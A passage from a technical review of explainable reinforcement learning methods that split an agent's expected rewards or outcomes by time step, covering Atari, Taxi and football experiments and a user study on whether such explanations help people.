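| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

One run per game isn't enough to show that the lists improve play, but they clearly don't ruin it. Training ran at 248 steps per second instead of 274, about 10% slower, partly because the teacher had to run as well. The lists describe the new agent and may not describe the teacher. The two agents' Q-values ended up close, but the teacher might have reached similar totals from differently timed rewards.

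### What the lists reveal

DQN's training limits each reward to between −1 and 1. If this leaves only rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving a reward at that step. In a Space Invaders example, the agent assigned high probability to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead. It spread the probability of the third and fourth rewards over several steps.

Because each step has its own output, it can also have its own saliency map. In one Breakout position, the map for the next reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. A saliency map of an ordinary Q-value would combine the two.

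In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues compared the rewards an agent expected if it fired at once with those it expected if it did nothing for a step. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, and the rewards it expected after that were almost the same in both cases. So it expected waiting to delay one reward, with no lasting harm.

The lists for these examples covered 40 steps. With gamma at 0.99, those steps carry only about a third of the total discount weight. In an endless game with steady rewards, the final entry would therefore hold the other two-thirds of the Q-value, without showing when those rewards arrive. Grouping steps extends the range, so that six entries of five steps each cover 30 steps, but it makes the timing less precise.

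### Expected outcomes at each step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the split by time to any outcome a user cares about. The outcome $o_t$ may be a reward, or an event that counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. For an event, the expected outcome at a step is the probability that the event happens at that step.

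They use *fixed-horizon TD learning*, which learns a separate value $Q_h$ for the discounted sum of the first $h$ outcomes:

$$Q_h(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q_h(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,o_t + \gamma Q_{h-1}(s_{t+1},a') - Q_h(s_t,a_t)\,], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

The action $a'$ comes from the policy they want to explain, whatever the agent did in the data. They can therefore compare actions that the policy chooses with ones it doesn't. Subtracting neighbouring values then isolates the expected outcome $h$ steps ahead:

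$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

On the slippery floor, the event could be collecting the treasure at C. If the agent goes on at A, the probability that it collects the treasure is 0.8 after two steps, 0.16 after three and 0.032 after four. A belief map would combine all of these into a single occupancy of 0.79.

Each $Q_h$ bootstraps only from the next shorter horizon, so no value depends on itself. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that estimates stored in a table converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes meet the same two conditions as in Q-learning.

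The explanation has to stop at some horizon $H$. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the part of the value it leaves out is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

The explanation must cover 22 steps to keep the omitted part below 1 when gamma is 0.9, and 459 steps when gamma is 0.99. These are worst-case numbers, and the omitted part is often much smaller if runs end early.

### A taxi that can run out of fuel

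Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi where it was. Running out of fuel brings a penalty of 100 and ends the run.

In the taxi example, two states differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. The explanation therefore showed a threshold between 9 and 10 units at which the policy changes, which neither Q-value would show. It also showed that the taxi might still refuel with 10 units if traffic delayed it early on.

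In another state, the policy moved south, although this carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east meant refuelling first, but that route was longer and its expected penalty for running out was similar. A designer who finds the risk too high could increase the penalty.

To check the predictions, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities from the known rules of the environment. The typical error was at most about 2.4 percentage points for any kind of event. The largest errors, averaged across ten runs, were 28 percentage points for the actions the policy chose and 78 for the others. A contrastive explanation relies on predictions for both of the actions it compares, so it could occasionally be badly wrong. Most errors were underestimates, because the values start at zero and a low estimate for one horizon lowers the estimates for longer ones.

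### Recent uses

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer questions about a trained agent in ordinary language. One model chooses an explanation method, and others write code and describe the results. To show expected outcomes, the system splits the reward into parts and simulates when each part will arrive. This avoids retraining the agent but requires a simulator.

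Kim and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. When the prompt included examples, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure doesn't measure whether the explanations help anyone, and they assessed the explanations only qualitatively.

Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) apply a similar split to data from 95 Japanese league matches in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*. For each player's action, they estimate the expected totals of three quantities: shots, possessions that end without a shot, and time with the ball in the attacking third. The Q-value is the sum of these totals, weighted by 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Such totals are called *successor features* because they extend the successor representation from visits to other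 quantities. Each feature takes the place of the reward in its own Bellman update, as described in the online note *Successor Representations*.

The split makes it easy to see how much each weight matters. The data have ten time steps per second, so one second with the ball in the attacking third adds 2 to an attacker's value. A single shot adds less than that if its value is a scoring probability. An analyst can change the weights and immediately see how the ranking of actions changes. But the totals describe how the players behaved in the recorded matches, and a team with different priorities would play differently.

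For players without the ball, an earlier type of model rated moving forward as the best action in 99.2% of situations. In the new model, the direction most often rated best accounted for only 17.6%. This is more plausible, but Ide and colleagues note that the models differ in several ways, so the split may not explain the change. Across 20 teams, the average Q-value had only a weak positive correlation (0.29) with the number of goals each team would be expected to score from its chances over the season.

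Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model to predict only how the futures of different actions differ. A simulator runs every action from the same state, with the same random events and the same later actions, and the model learns how each action's future departs from the average. In four physics simulations with added irrelevant motion, this method ranked actions better than predicting each future in full. It suits contrastive explanations, but it removes everything the futures have in common, so a crash that will happen whatever the agent does won't appear in the explanation.

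### Averages are not scenarios

All these methods learn averages over possible futures, even when they list each step separately. For example, one gamble could give a reward of 1 after either one step or two, with equal probability. Another could give a reward of 1 at both steps or nothing at all, also with equal probability. The expected reward at each step is 0.5 in both gambles, so splitting it by time step can't distinguish a guaranteed reward from a 50% chance of getting nothing. Belief maps have the same problem. If an agent goes to one of two rooms at random, its map gives both rooms some weight, although no run includes both.

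Event probabilities help if the designer chooses the right events. The probability that a run ends with no reward, for example, would distinguish the gambles. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that future work predict full distributions of outcomes, but even a distribution for each step wouldn't show which outcomes occur together. Simulated runs show this, so they remain useful alongside the learned averages.

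Combining the splits gives more detail, but the agent must learn more numbers. With six kinds of event and 30 time steps, it needs 180 for every action in every state. Towers and colleagues tested their lists on Atari games, but they point out that nobody had shown splits by state scale to complex environments.

### Do the explanations help people?

None of the papers on belief maps, temporal reward decomposition or temporal policy decomposition tested its explanations on users. There is better evidence on explanations that split expected reward by kind. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected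 reward of each kind, or both.

The participants predicted each choice before seeing the agent's action and the explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only the group with both saliency maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who didn't was also significant, but the same comparison for the maps showed only a marginal difference.

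The bars helped some participants find a flaw in the agent's values, which predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even though the trained agent attacked them only when it had no other choice. The agent had learned by SARSA, so its values still included the effects of random attacks it had made while exploring. Eight participants noticed the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

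The explanations helped less with prediction. No group became more accurate over the session, and the most helpful explanation varied from one decision to the next. For one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health mattered. For three others, the group with both maps and bars did worst and the group without explanations did best.

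Some participants who were given both complained that there was too much to take in. Their group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The bars showed only six kinds of reward for each action, while a belief map for Taxi can have thousands of entries. Designers would probably have to select or group the entries before showing them to users.
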